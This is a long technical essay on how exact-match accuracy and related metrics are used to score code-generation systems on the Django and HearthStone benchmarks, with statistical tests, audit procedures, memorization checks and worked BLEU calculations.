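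A system can, however, choose among its candidates without seeing the reference. Yin and Neubig (2018), in *TRANX*, did this for WikiSQL, a set of 80,654 questions paired with database queries over Wikipedia tables. They ran the candidate queries on the table and threw out those that returned nothing. Exact match rose from 62.6% to 68.4%. The gain is legitimate because a user with the table could do the same, but a system given only the question and the column names could not. A score should come with a note on how the system selected its answer.

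Finally, training involves chance, so the same system can score differently each time someone trains it. Yin and Neubig average their results over three runs. This explains their score of 16.2% on HearthStone's 66 test cards, which a single run could not produce, since 10 matches would give 15.2% and 11 would give 16.7%. The score fits a total of 32 matches across the three runs. An average is a better guide to what another team would get than the best run, and reporting the best run would favour whoever trained their system most often.

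## Reading and comparing published Django scores

Between 2016 and 2022, the top exact-match score on Django rose from 62.3% to about 82%. Most of the gain came before 2020, and the leading systems' scores since then are too close to rank with confidence.

Ling and colleagues published the first score, and Yin and Neubig beat it a year later by generating syntax trees. *Retrieval-Based Neural Code Generation* (Hayati, Olivier and colleagues, 2018) added a retrieval step to that system. The result, ReCode, finds training descriptions similar to the new one and makes the system more likely to reuse pieces of their code. TranX is Yin and Neubig's successor to their first system, and the 2019 reranker reorders another system's candidate programs. TAE (target autoencoding) uses BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text, and was also trained on Python code that has no English descriptions.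 MarianCG is a machine-translation model fine-tuned to write code. LUKEMarian, a later system of the same kind, comes from *Leveraging pre-trained language models for code generation* (Soliman, Shaheen and Hadhoud, 2024).

The figures marked "leaderboard" come from Papers With Code 2's *Code Generation on Django*, which republishes an archived list of results.

| Year | System | Exact match (%) | Lines matched, of 1,805 | Source of the figure |
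|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Latent Predictor Network | 62.3 | 1,125 | its own paper |
| 2017 | Yin and Neubig's first system | 71.6 | 1,292 | its own paper |
| 2018 | ReCode | 72.8 | 1,314 | its own paper |
| 2018 | TranX | 73.7 | 1,330 | its own paper |
| 2019 | Reranker | 80.2 | 1,448 | leaderboard |
| 2021 | TAE | 81.03 | 1,463 | a later paper and the leaderboard |
| 2022 | Beau and Crabbé's system | 79.77 | 1,440 | its own paper |
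| 2022 | MarianCG | 81.83 | 1,477 | leaderboard |
| 2024 | LUKEMarian | 78.5 | 1,417 | leaderboard |

The leaderboard contains at least one error. It lists 81.03% for TAE and again for Beau and Crabbé, whose paper reports that figure for TAE and 79.77% for their own system. It also labels their entry "w/mined", meaning trained with extra pairs collected automatically from a programming forum, but they used those pairs only for CoNaLa.

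TAE has three scores. Its developers first announced 80.75% in January 2021, and later comparisons use 81.03%. The second figure is probably an average over several runs, since no single run on 1,805 lines can produce it (1,462 matches give 81.00% and 1,463 give 81.05%). The code release, BorealisAI's *Code generation from natural language with less prior and more monolingual data* (2021), includes a trained copy that scores 81.77%. That copy matches 1,476 lines, one fewer than MarianCG. MarianCG therefore leads TAE by about 14 lines if the 81.03% figure is used, or by one line if the released copy is used. The scores of MarianCG and the released copy may each be the best of several runs.

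MarianCG may not hold the record either. The *Django* page on Wizwand, another results site, lists a top accuracy of 83 but doesn't name the system.

### Results since 2024

The newest scores on the leaderboard, which range from 65.32% to 78.5%, are for systems by Soliman and colleagues. Nobody appears to have published an exact-match score on this dataset for any of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The table therefore covers small, specially trained systems and can't show how well today's models write Python.

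Researchers have mostly moved to other data. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) still uses HearthStone, along with CoNaLa and the Java dataset CONCODE, but not Django. Recent "Django" accuracies on results sites, such as the 52.23 at the top of Wizwand's *Issue Resolution on SWE-Bench Django Verified (test)* in January 2026, are for the issue-repair task.

### Sampling error

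The 1,805 test lines are a sample of all the lines that someone might want a system to write, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. If the lines are independent of each other, the standard error of M, written as a fraction, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{M(1-M)}{N}}$$

For MarianCG, the standard error is √(0.8183 × 0.1817 / 1,805), or 0.91 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 80.0% to 83.6%. The scores for TAE and the reranker both fall inside this interval. The true uncertainty is probably a little larger, because lines from the same project resemble each other and some occur more than once.

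This interval is useful for a single score, but it's a poor way to compare two systems that worked on the same descriptions. Some lines are easy for both and some are hard for both, and neither kind helps to decide which system is better. A paired test, here McNemar's test, uses only the lines that one system matched and the other missed. If system A alone matched b lines and system B alone matched c lines, then

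$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, then p < 0.05, which means two equally good systems would show a difference this large less than 5% of the time.

MarianCG's lead over TAE's 81.03% means that b − c, the number of examples only MarianCG got right minus the number only TAE got right, is about 14. Whether the lead is statistically significant also depends on b + c, which can't be calculated from the published scores.

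| Lines that only one system matched | Split | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 to 8 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 32 to 18 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 57 to 43 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 107 to 93 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 546 | 280 to 266 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The last row is roughly what one would expect if the two systems' failures were unrelated. The lead would be significant only if the systems disagreed on no more than about 50 lines, which would require TAE to have missed about 310 of the 328 lines that MarianCG missed. That much overlap seems unlikely for systems built on different pretrained models, so my best reading is a tie. Anyone with both sets of outputs could check this in a few minutes, which is a good reason for researchers to publish their outputs along with the score.

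The early gains are much harder to explain by chance. Yin and Neubig's first system beat Ling and colleagues' by 9.3 points, or 168 lines. In the least favourable case for that lead, the two systems never failed on the same line and so disagreed on 1,193 lines, but z would still be about 4.9. The same calculation for the reranker's lead over TranX gives about 4.1.

### ReCode's significance tests and HearthStone

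Most of these papers report no significance test. Hayati and colleagues tested ReCode against Yin and Neubig's first system using bootstrap resampling with 10,000 samples. In the usual version of this method, each sample consists of 1,805 test lines drawn at random, with repeats allowed. Researchers score both systems on every sample and count how often the system that originally scored higher no longer does.

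On Django, ReCode scored 72.8% and the older system it builds on scored 71.6%, a difference of about 22 lines, and the significance test gave p < 0.001. A McNemar test would give that result for a 22-line lead only if the two systems' results differed on about 44 lines or fewer. So small a number is possible because ReCode keeps the older system's neural model and changes only the probabilities it uses while generating code. Hayati and colleagues don't report how many lines differed, so readers can't check this.

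ReCode's lead on HearthStone was larger in percentage points, 19.6% against 16.2%, but it amounts to only about two cards and was not statistically significant (p > 0.3). Hayati and colleagues conclude that the two systems are on par on this dataset, and they call exact match a less reliable measure for code this long. ReCode's lead in BLEU was significant on both datasets, probably because BLEU also rises with small improvements in cards that still don't match.

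With 66 test cards, small differences in exact match cannot be statistically significant. Rabinovich and colleagues' 22.7% is 15 cards, and a system that scored 27.3% would have matched 18. The most favourable case for the new system is that it matched the original 15 plus three more. But if two equally good systems disagreed on three cards, all three would favour the same system a quarter of the time. It takes at least six disagreements, all in one system's favour, to bring p below 0.05. Six cards are 9.1 percentage points, whereas six lines on Django are 0.33 points.

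Small changes in score mean little on the HearthStone dataset. When Yin and Neubig removed one component from their system, its score rose from 16.2% to 16.7%, which is one extra match across three runs of 66 cards.

None of these tests accounts for random variation between training runs. Beau and Crabbé trained each version of their system five times and scored it on Django's development lines. The standard deviation was only 0.19 points for some versions, but 1.54 for the full version with BERT, grammar rules, copying and name substitution. Two runs of that version could easily differ by two points, more than twice MarianCG's lead over TAE. A significance test on one run of each system may therefore detect a real difference between two trained models that would disappear after retraining.

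### Differences in preparation and scoring

Scores in two papers can come from the same 1,805 lines but different tasks. Beau and Crabbé's experiments show how much substituting variable names affects scores. The figures below are exact-match percentages on the development lines for versions that can copy words but don't use grammar rules. The LSTM is an older kind of neural network, trained here from scratch.

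| Part that reads the description | Original names | Substituted names |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 62.85 | 70.46 |
| BERT | 37.96 | 76.00 |

Substituting the names added 7.6 points with the LSTM and 38 with BERT. BERT scored more than five points above the LSTM with substitution, but far below it without. A team using either method would have described its measure as exact-match accuracy on Django.

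Baselines vary between papers as well. Ling and colleagues, Yin and Neubig, and Hayati and colleagues each tested a standard neural network with attention, a mechanism that lets the network focus on different words of the description as it generates code. On the same test lines, these networks scored 38.8%, 45.1% and 13.9%, respectively. Their designs differed somewhat. For example, Ling and colleagues' network wrote code one character at a time, and Yin and Neubig's replaced unknown words. The same system would appear to improve much more over the 13.9% baseline than over the 45.1% baseline.

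Details about a score can get lost when one paper copies it from another. In Yin and Neubig's first paper, Dong and Lapata's original system scored 28.9% on Django, and a version that Yin and Neubig modified to handle rare words scored 39.4%. Their TranX paper lists only the 39.4%, under Dong and Lapata's names.

BLEU scores are another sign that papers measure differently. Beau and Crabbé's system and MarianCG are about two points apart in exact match, but their listed BLEU scores are about 80 and 90. Different averaging methods may explain part of this gap. Yin and Neubig average the BLEU scores of individual lines. Beau and Crabbé use corpus-level BLEU, which pools token sequences from all lines to calculate one score, so long lines count for more.

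A paper's BLEU score and its exact-match percentage, M, help to tell the two methods apart. If the paper averages BLEU over lines, and every exact match scores 100, the lines that don't match must have an average BLEU of (BLEU − M) / (1 − M/100).

| System | Exact match | BLEU | Implied average BLEU of the non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Neubig's first system | 71.6 | 84.5 | 45 |
| ReCode | 72.8 | 84.7 | 44 |
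| Beau and Crabbé's system | 79.77 | 79.86 | 0.4 |
| MarianCG | 81.83 | 90.41 | 47 |

An average of 0.4 would mean that Beau and Crabbé's failed lines had almost nothing in common with their references, but the examples in their paper show otherwise. The figure makes sense only because their BLEU isn't an average over lines. MarianCG's 47 is close to the figures for the two systems that do average, so it may be an average too. If so, much of the ten-point gap comes from the difference in formulas. BLEU also depends on choices such as how a script splits code into tokens and whether it restores the quoted strings before scoring.

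If two papers' pipelines differ enough to produce such a gap in BLEU, a two-point difference in exact match is weak evidence that one model is better, though none of this proves that the exact-match scores are wrong.

Scores from different sets of lines aren't comparable either. Beau and Crabbé's full system averaged 75.32% on the development lines and scored 79.77% on the test lines, so comparing one paper's development score with another's test score could create or hide a gap of four points. The same system matched only 4.5% of the references in another dataset, CoNaLa, where the descriptions share far fewer words with the code.

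Comparisons within one paper are usually the most trustworthy, because one team has prepared the data and scored both systems in the same way. TranX, for instance, scored 73.7% with a component that passes information down the syntax tree and 72.7% without it, both averaged over three runs. Beau and Crabbé's system scored 79.77% with grammar rules and 79.61% without them, a difference of three lines. The rules barely changed the exact-match score, although they clearly helped by making all of the system's output valid Python, compared with 92% on average without them.

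## Checking the verdicts by hand

Exact-match accuracy doesn't show how many correct programs were rejected, so someone has to read the rejected ones. Yin and Neubig did this for their own system in 2017. They randomly sampled 100 failed outputs from Django and 50 from HearthStone, and judged that around 2% were equivalent to the reference programs.

The programs they mention differed from their references in parameter names or default values, for example `for i in range(0, len(result)):` versus `for i in range(len(result)):`.

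Most of the other Django failures were real errors. The third column below gives each share multiplied by 28.4%, the proportion of test lines that the system failed to match.

| Cause | Share of Django failures | Points of accuracy lost | An output that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to copy a variable name into the right place | 30% | 8.5 | `for p in p[1:]:` for `for p in parts[1:]:` |
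| Code does only part of the task | 25% | 7.1 | `if isinstance(elt, Choice):`, without `NonCapture` |
| Malformed English description | 10% | 2.8 | |
| Preprocessing error | 5% | 1.4 | |
| Several causes, or none that was easy to name | 30% | 8.5 | |

The five shares add up to 100%, so the equivalent programs must be in the last row. Their exact number is unclear because "around 2%" covers both datasets, and 2% of 150 outputs is three programs. Yin and Neubig also attribute every failed card to a partly implemented effect, such as a Darkscale Healer that deals 2 damage when it should restore 2 health. If that is literally true, none of the failed cards was equivalent and all three programs came from Django, so the Django count is probably two or three in 100.

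### Correcting the score

Let f be the share of non-matches that are nevertheless correct. With M written as a fraction, a system fails to match 1 − M of the items, and a share f of those deserve credit. If every match is also correct, the corrected accuracy is

$$C = M + (1 - M)f$$

For Yin and Neubig's system on Django, C = 0.716 + 0.284 × 0.02, or 72.2%. The correction adds about 10 lines to the 1,292 that matched.

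A sample of 100 leaves f uncertain. If it contained two correct programs, the 95% interval for f would run from 0.2% to 7%. At the lower limit, two or more correct programs would turn up only about 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, two or fewer would be equally rare. This interval puts corrected accuracy between 71.7% and 73.6%. With three correct programs in the sample, the estimate of corrected accuracy would be 72.5%, with a range of 71.8% to 74.0%.

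When two systems have the same f, the correction shrinks the gap between them slightly but can't change their order. A lower-scoring system can overtake only if a larger share of its failures are correct. Ling and colleagues' system matched 62.3% of the lines, so about 26% of its failures would have to be correct for it to reach 72.2%. The order is much easier to reverse when scores are close. MarianCG scored 81.83% and TAE scored 81.03%, so if f is 2% for MarianCG, TAE would catch up with an f of about 6%.

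It's also easy to confuse a percentage of the failures with percentage points of accuracy. In *A Grammar-Based Structural CNN Decoder for Code Generation*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2018) credit Yin and Neubig with a gain of about 2 points on HearthStone, from 16.2% to 18.2%. The 2% was a share of the failures, so the corrected accuracy is 17.9%. The difference is less than one card out of 66. On Django, the same mistake would give 73.6% instead of 72.2%, and that 1.4-point difference is larger than MarianCG's lead over TAE.

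### Hand-adjusted HearthStone scores

Sun and colleagues also read the output of their own HearthStone system. They gave credit to programs that were obviously correct but differed from the reference in a variable name or in whether a call named its arguments. The system's score rose from 18 cards (27.3%) to 20 (30.3%), so two of the 48 non-matches were correct and f was about 4%.

For the card Gnoll, the system wrote `def create_minion(self, p):`, and its program differed from the reference only in naming the parameter `p` instead of `player`. The method never uses that parameter, so the card plays the same. The reference for another card uses the name `p`, so the system probably learned it from the dataset.

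TreeGen, a later system tested on the same cards, scored 31.8% by exact match and 33.3% when its developers allowed renamed variables, a gain of one card. A version that read the card descriptions as plain text stayed at 25.8%. Two experimental versions scored 27.3% and 25.8% by exact match, a difference of one card, but both scored 28.8% with renamed variables allowed.

Sun and colleagues' system scores 30.3% with credit for renamed variables, but they list no adjusted score for Rabinovich and colleagues' system. The fair comparison is therefore between the exact-match scores, 27.3% for Sun and colleagues' system and 22.7% for Rabinovich and colleagues' system.

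### Why these checks give lower bounds

Readers find the correct programs that are easy to recognise. The table orders some types of false negative roughly by how much a reader has to know to accept the program as correct.

| Difference | Reference | Rejected program | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter name | `def create_minion(self, player):` | `def create_minion(self, p):` | that no call passes the argument by name |
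| Default value | `range(len(result))` | `range(0, len(result))` | the default of `range` |
| Argument name | `convert_to_task(task, debug_enabled=self.debug_enabled)` | `convert_to_task(task, self.debug_enabled)` | the order of the function's parameters |
| Rewritten condition | `isinstance(elt, (Choice, NonCapture))` | `isinstance(elt, Choice) or isinstance(elt, NonCapture)` | how `isinstance` treats a list of classes |
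| Different method | draw a calculated number of cards | draw until the hands are equal | the rules of the game |

Sun and colleagues did not check for the last type, less obvious ways of implementing the same effect, so they call their adjusted score a lower bound.

Looking only for equivalence also leaves out programs that behave differently from the reference but still satisfy the description. For *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation* (2022), researchers read 100 programs that exact match had rejected, each meant to revise code as a reviewer had asked. Six were equivalent to the reference, and another 56 were valid alternatives. So f is 6% if only equivalent programs are counted, and 62% if all valid programs are.

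*Code Review Automation* (2024) later checked the same system and found only 15.66% of its programs correct, even though the readers could also accept programs that differed from the reference. The difference from the earlier figure is too large to be sampling error. The two groups of readers probably had different standards for what counts as doing what the reviewer asked, so an audit should state its standard with examples.

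Readers can also be too generous and accept a program that looks like the reference but behaves differently, especially if nobody runs it. A hand-adjusted score is a lower bound only if every program the readers accepted works.

### Why f may be higher for other models

The 2% comes from a system trained on Django's own code, and the items allow little variation in how the code is written. Beau and Crabbé estimate that about 70% of the items are simple operations such as function declarations and imports.

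A general-purpose model hasn't learned the project's habits, so exact match probably rejects more of its working code. *Code Review Automation* evaluated ChatGPT through a manual reading of its answers instead of exact match, because the model had not been trained to answer in the dataset's format.

*Less Is More* (2026) provides some evidence that f is higher in such models. Qwen 72B, a general model, wrote queries for a code-analysis tool, and 26.7% of them matched the reference while 43.3% returned the same result. If every matching query returned the right result, about 23% of the non-matching ones did too, although a wrong query can return the right result by luck.

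A model can also pick up a project's style from code it is shown, without training on the dataset. *Enhancing Project-Specific Code Completion by Inferring Internal API Information* (2025), the source of the `convert_to_task` example, tested general code models on unfinished lines and showed them related code from the same project. Only three of 50 non-matches (6%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 17%) were equivalent to the reference. The surrounding code probably led the models to follow the project's style.

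Applying Yin and Neubig's 2% to a current model's Django score would therefore require a new check. A model that matched 60% of the lines would equal their corrected score of 72.2% if about 30% of its non-matching outputs were correct.

### Faults in the items

An output can also fail because the test item is flawed. In Yin and Neubig's sample of 100 Django failures, 15 were due to malformed descriptions or preprocessing errors. If that share holds across all Django failures, flawed items account for about 4.3 points of accuracy, or 77 test lines, with a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 6.7 points.

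These failures don't belong in f, because the programs are still wrong, but they limit how high a score can go. If no system could solve those 77 lines, the maximum would be about 96%. The real maximum is higher, since a system with better preprocessing would avoid some of the errors, and a well-trained one might guess what a garbled description meant. Bad items also make up a larger share of the failures as scores rise. MarianCG missed 328 lines, so the same 77 would be nearly a quarter of its failures.

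Removing bad items from the total is reasonable only if the auditors also look for them among the matches. Dropping just the 77 failed lines would raise Yin and Neubig's score from 71.6% to 74.8%, but some of the 1,292 matched lines may have bad descriptions too. *Code Review Automation* inspected both matches and non-matches and found that about 25% of the items were faulty. In some, the reviewer's comment referred to code that the system could not see.

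Benchmarks that run tests also have bad items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 repair tasks, in which engineers found serious problems in 59.4%. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix with a different function name fails. The engineers had chosen tasks that an earlier model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the rest in this round.

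Bad items are less common in some newer benchmarks. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tests whether models can build whole codebases from written specifications. Its developers used a language model to examine the failures in 744 attempts, and it attributed at least one failure to the task in 3.9% of the attempts. Ignoring those failures would have changed the result from fail to pass in 2.2%.

### Wrong references

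A wrong reference gives credit to systems that reproduce its error and none to those that avoid it. *Fyan* (2026) gives an example from formal mathematics, where systems translate ordinary mathematical statements into a language that a computer can check. One statement concerned the lowest error of any rule in a given set. The benchmark's reference translation also let rules outside the set contribute a value of zero, so the lowest error could be zero even if no rule in the set had zero error. A candidate translation that considered only the rules in the set was more faithful to the original statement, but the benchmark's equivalence checker did not accept it.

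To allow for such errors, let g be the share of matches that don't work. The formula becomes

$$C = M(1 - g) + (1 - M)f$$

Even a small g matters when M is high, because matches then outnumber failures. On Django, Yin and Neubig's 2% adds 0.57 points, which a g of only 0.8% would cancel. They read only failed outputs, so their check provides no estimate of g.

### Matches recalled from training

A program can also match the reference and work without showing that the system can write programs. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) distinguish three ways a model might produce a known algorithm. It can work out a solution from the problem, rebuild one from what it has learned about the algorithm, or recite a stored text almost word for word. Exact match gives all three the same score. A recited line that works is not a false positive, but it is poor evidence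 of how well the model would write new code.

Memorization is a serious concern for Django because its source code is public, and many developers train their models on public code. OpenAI found that models could reproduce fixes from repair tasks drawn from Django. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the task's description and its fix, which changed the pattern Django uses to check usernames.

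In another test, GPT-5.2 received a task's identifier and part of its description. It produced the same check that Django's developers had added, `if username is None or password is None`, followed by an early return. OpenAI describes this as the exact reference fix, but the model put the check before the code that looks for the username under another name, while the developers had put it after. With the model's version, a site that passes the username as `email` would reject every login.

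A model can also remember names that a description leaves out. The tests for one Django task require an `edit_only` parameter, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A model that remembered Django would have the same advantage under exact match whenever a description omitted a name. OpenAI's tests didn't cover the one-line dataset, so their results make recall likely there but don't measure it.

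#### Measuring recall

A match alone doesn't prove that a model has memorised code, since many lines are easy to predict. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) therefore compared models with earlier versions that had not yet trained on the code. They gave both versions the start of a function and looked for near-verbatim completions. The 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions after training on them, but the earlier version had already produced 1.2%. Across all their tests, the later version reproduced 0.3% to 1.0% of functions nearly verbatim when the earlier version did not.

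These rates are low, but the functions were only 10 to 50 lines long and the models were fairly small. The larger OLMo-3 model memorised more than the smaller one. *E2E-SWE* measured the share of 12-token sequences in a model's code that also occurred in the public project on which the task was based. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, this share was above 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks. For eight of the 13 models, it was not above 50% on any task.

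Code that looks like the original often behaves differently. Meeus and colleagues found that 66.9% of the functions flagged for similar text failed their test of equivalent behaviour. In *E2E-SWE*, the three Claude models' pass rates on high-overlap tasks differed from their rates on the other tasks by −0.6, +9.6 and +5.3 points. With so few tasks, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

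The older Django systems had seen some of the test lines, although they had not trained on all of GitHub. The retrieval baseline showed that at least about 265 test lines also occur in the training data. If Yin and Neubig's system matched all of those, it matched about 66.7% of the remaining 1,540. Common lines such as `return False` recur in a project, and a user would want the system to get them right, so it makes sense to report the two groups separately.

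The cleanest check on a current model uses code written after its training data ends. *Enhancing Project-Specific Code Completion by Inferring Internal API Information* reports a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended in November 2024, on 50 lines from projects created after March 2025. With the paper's method of finding relevant project code, the model completed 19 correctly. On the Django dataset, an auditor could change `parts` to `pieces` in both a description and its reference. A model that recites Django would still write `parts` instead of following the description, so a fall in the score after many such changes would be a sign of recall.

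### How to run an audit

A manual check starts with a random sample of the failures, and the sample's size depends on how precisely you need to know the corrected accuracy. An error of 10 points in f changes the corrected score by 2.8 points on Django, where M is 71.6%, and by 8.4 points on HearthStone, where M is 16.2%. The table shows what you could conclude about Yin and Neubig's Django result from different samples if 2% of the failures in each were correct.

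| Failures read | Correct | 95% interval for f | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.1% to 10.7% | 71.6% to 74.6% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% | 71.7% to 73.6% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.6% to 5.0% | 71.8% to 73.0% |
| all 513 | 10 | no sampling error | 72.2% |

One person could read all 513 lines in about 17 hours, at two minutes a line. HearthStone has so few test cards that sampling is unnecessary.

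The common sample-size formula is less useful here. *Code Review Automation* used it to aim for 167 valid items per group, enough to estimate a share to within 10 points at 99% confidence. That margin is fine for shares near 50%, but too wide to be of much use for an f of 2%.

Auditors can find more correct programs by concentrating on near misses, but they need to weight the results by group size to estimate the overall rate. *An Empirical Study on the Usage of BERT Models for Code Completion* (2021) sorted failures into four bands by how much editing they needed and sampled 25 from each. Suppose the closest band held 50 of Django's 513 failures, and five of its 25 sampled programs were correct, with none correct in the other bands. The unweighted rate would be 5 out of 100, or 5%. Weighting by band size gives an estimate of 10 correct programs (20% of 50), or about 2% of all failures.

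The sample should also include some matches, mixed in with the failures so that readers don't know which is which. If readers find no broken programs among the matches, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit on g at 3 divided by the number checked, or about 3% for 100 matches.

#### Labelling the programs

Two people should label every program independently, without knowing which system wrote it. They should first see only the description and the generated code, and decide whether the code does what the description asks. They can then look at the reference and choose one of these labels.

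| Label | Meaning | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | behaves like a sound reference on every allowed input | correct |
| Alternative | behaves differently, but satisfies the description | correct |
| Wrong | does not satisfy the description | wrong |
| Faulty item | the description, reference or preprocessing is at fault | a separate total |
| Undecided | the reader lacks the code or knowledge to judge | a separate total |

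Showing readers the reference too early encourages them to look for resemblance to it. For the same reason, the engineers in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* judged each repair task themselves before seeing an automated analysis of it. Five engineers reviewed each task and passed on disagreements for further investigation.

Disagreement between readers matters a lot when f is small. In *Code Review Automation*, two readers disagreed on 18% of ChatGPT's code reviews and revisions, and a third person decided those cases. If f is really 2% and readers mistakenly accept 2% of the wrong programs, the measured f is about 4%, twice the true value. The BERT study had a second reader check only the programs that the first had called equivalent. This catches programs accepted by mistake, but not correct ones that the first reader rejected.

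Running the code can settle many undecided cases. Meeus and colleagues had AI agents set up the environment each function needed, run it and its counterpart on about ten inputs, and compare everything they did, including errors and changes to files. The agents reached a conclusion for about 90% of the functions, taking about two minutes per Python function. Agreement on ten inputs doesn't prove that two functions always behave the same, and the study's threshold allowed two of the ten results to differ. An audit should require all ten to agree, then have a person read the code.

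A language model can also suggest which failures to read first. Meeus and colleagues' best judge found 68% of the equivalent functions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. At those rates, it would flag about 12 of Django's 513 failures, seven of them correct programs and five incorrect, and would miss three correct programs. Because of these errors, its count can't replace reading a random sample.

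#### Reporting the result

The report should give counts as well as percentages so that readers can calculate the interval. If two of the sampled Django failures from Yin and Neubig's system were correct, the report might read: "The system matched 71.6% of 1,805 lines. Two of 100 randomly chosen failures were correct (95% interval for f: 0.2% to 7.0%), which puts corrected accuracy between 71.7% and 73.6%. We did not check the matches."

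That range covers only the uncertainty about f on these test lines. A different sample of test lines could change M itself by about 2.1 points in either direction, several times the 0.6 points that the correction adds.

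## Giving partial credit to near-correct programs

Exact match gives no partial credit, so many papers also report a score that does. "Near-correct" can mean that a program needs only a little editing before it works, or that it already behaves correctly on most inputs, and what the score should measure depends on which is meant.

A program's text can closely resemble a correct solution while its output is often wrong, and the reverse is also common. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) shows a function that checks whether a word is a palindrome by comparing letters from both ends. Replacing its `!=` with `==` changes one character, and the two versions are 99% alike by the paper's measure, but the altered function rejects "level" and accepts "ab". Conversely, a function that recognises prime numbers by looking them up in a list of the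 primes below 1,000 is right for every small number, but making it work for large ones requires writing the actual calculation.

Dristi and Dwyer automatically made small changes to programs to produce 2,652 altered versions, then ran each version and its original on at least 1,000 generated inputs. On average, the two looked 92% alike but gave the same output on only 9% of the inputs. They designed the benchmark to target misleading pairs, so the 9% figure isn't typical of small mistakes.

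The Django line `base_lang = get_language().split()[0]` is near-correct in both its text and its behavior. It lacks only the three characters `'-'`, and it gives the right result for any language code without a hyphen, such as "fr".

Finding out how often a program behaves correctly requires running it. The APPS developers reported the share of tests passed on their set of coding problems because so few programs passed them all. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) chose not to use that measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The partial-credit scores that papers report for Django and HearthStone compare only the text of two programs, so at best they measure how much editing a program still needs.

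### BLEU, edit similarity and CodeBLEU

BLEU comes from machine translation. The usual version, BLEU-4, compares sequences of one to four tokens:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = BP \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4} \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here p₁ is the fraction of the generated program's tokens that occur in the reference, p₂ is the same fraction for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and so on. A sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a system gains nothing by repeating a correct token. The generated program has c tokens and the reference has r. BP is the brevity penalty, which stops a system from scoring well by writing only a few tokens that are likely to match. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

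Edit similarity is based on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other:

$$\text{edit similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(\hat{y}, y)}{\max(|\hat{y}|, |y|)}$$

The vertical bars stand for length in characters. Identical programs score 1.

CodeBLEU is a weighted average of four parts:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weighted}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{tree}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{flow}}$$

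The weighted BLEU counts keywords such as `for` and `return` more heavily than other tokens, usually five times as much according to Naik. The tree part is the fraction of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the generated program's syntax tree. The flow part is the same fraction for data flows, which record where each value comes from.

*CSSG* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why data flow matters. Suppose a program sets `x = 1` and then `y = x + 1`. The lines `z = x + 1` and `z = y + 1` have syntax trees of the same shape, but the first sets `z` to 2 and the second sets it to 3. Comparing data flows can detect the difference because `z` depends on a different variable in each line.

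CodeBLEU is still common. Dristi and Dwyer found 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used it in an evaluation.

### Two Django lines scored by hand

Both generated lines below come from Yin and Neubig's system and score zero on exact match. The loop works, but the `get_language` line doesn't. Each bracket, comma, dot and colon counts as one token, as does the quoted string `'-'`.

| | Wrong line | Working line |
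|---|---|---|
| Generated | `base_lang = get_language().split()[0]` | `for i in range(0, len(result)):` |
| Reference | `base_lang = get_language().split('-')[0]` | `for i in range(len(result)):` |
| Tokens, generated and reference | 12 and 13 | 13 and 11 |
| Single tokens found in the reference | 12 of 12 | 11 of 13 |
| Pairs found | 10 of 11 | 9 of 12 |
| Sequences of three found | 8 of 10 | 7 of 11 |
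| Sequences of four found | 6 of 9 | 5 of 10 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.920 | 1 |
| **BLEU-4** | **76.8** | **67.0** |
| Edit similarity | 0.925 | 0.903 |

For the wrong line, the four fractions multiply to 0.485. The fourth root of that is 0.834, and the brevity penalty reduces it to 0.768. For the working line, the product is 0.202, its fourth root is 0.670, and there is no penalty.

The wrong line scores almost ten points higher because everything it contains is also in the reference. It loses one pair because `( )` occurs twice in it but only once in the reference. The working line has two extra tokens, `0` and the comma, which break up the sequences around them and account for all three missing pairs and all five missing sequences of four. The `0` doesn't change the result, but BLEU doesn't account for what `range` does.

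Which of the two lines scores higher depends on the tokeniser. If a script splits `'-'` into three tokens, the reference grows to 15 tokens, the brevity penalty falls to 0.779, and the wrong line scores 65.0, just below the working one. Edit similarity also ranks the wrong line higher, but only because that line is longer. Both lines differ from their references by three characters, which is a smaller share of 40 than of 31.

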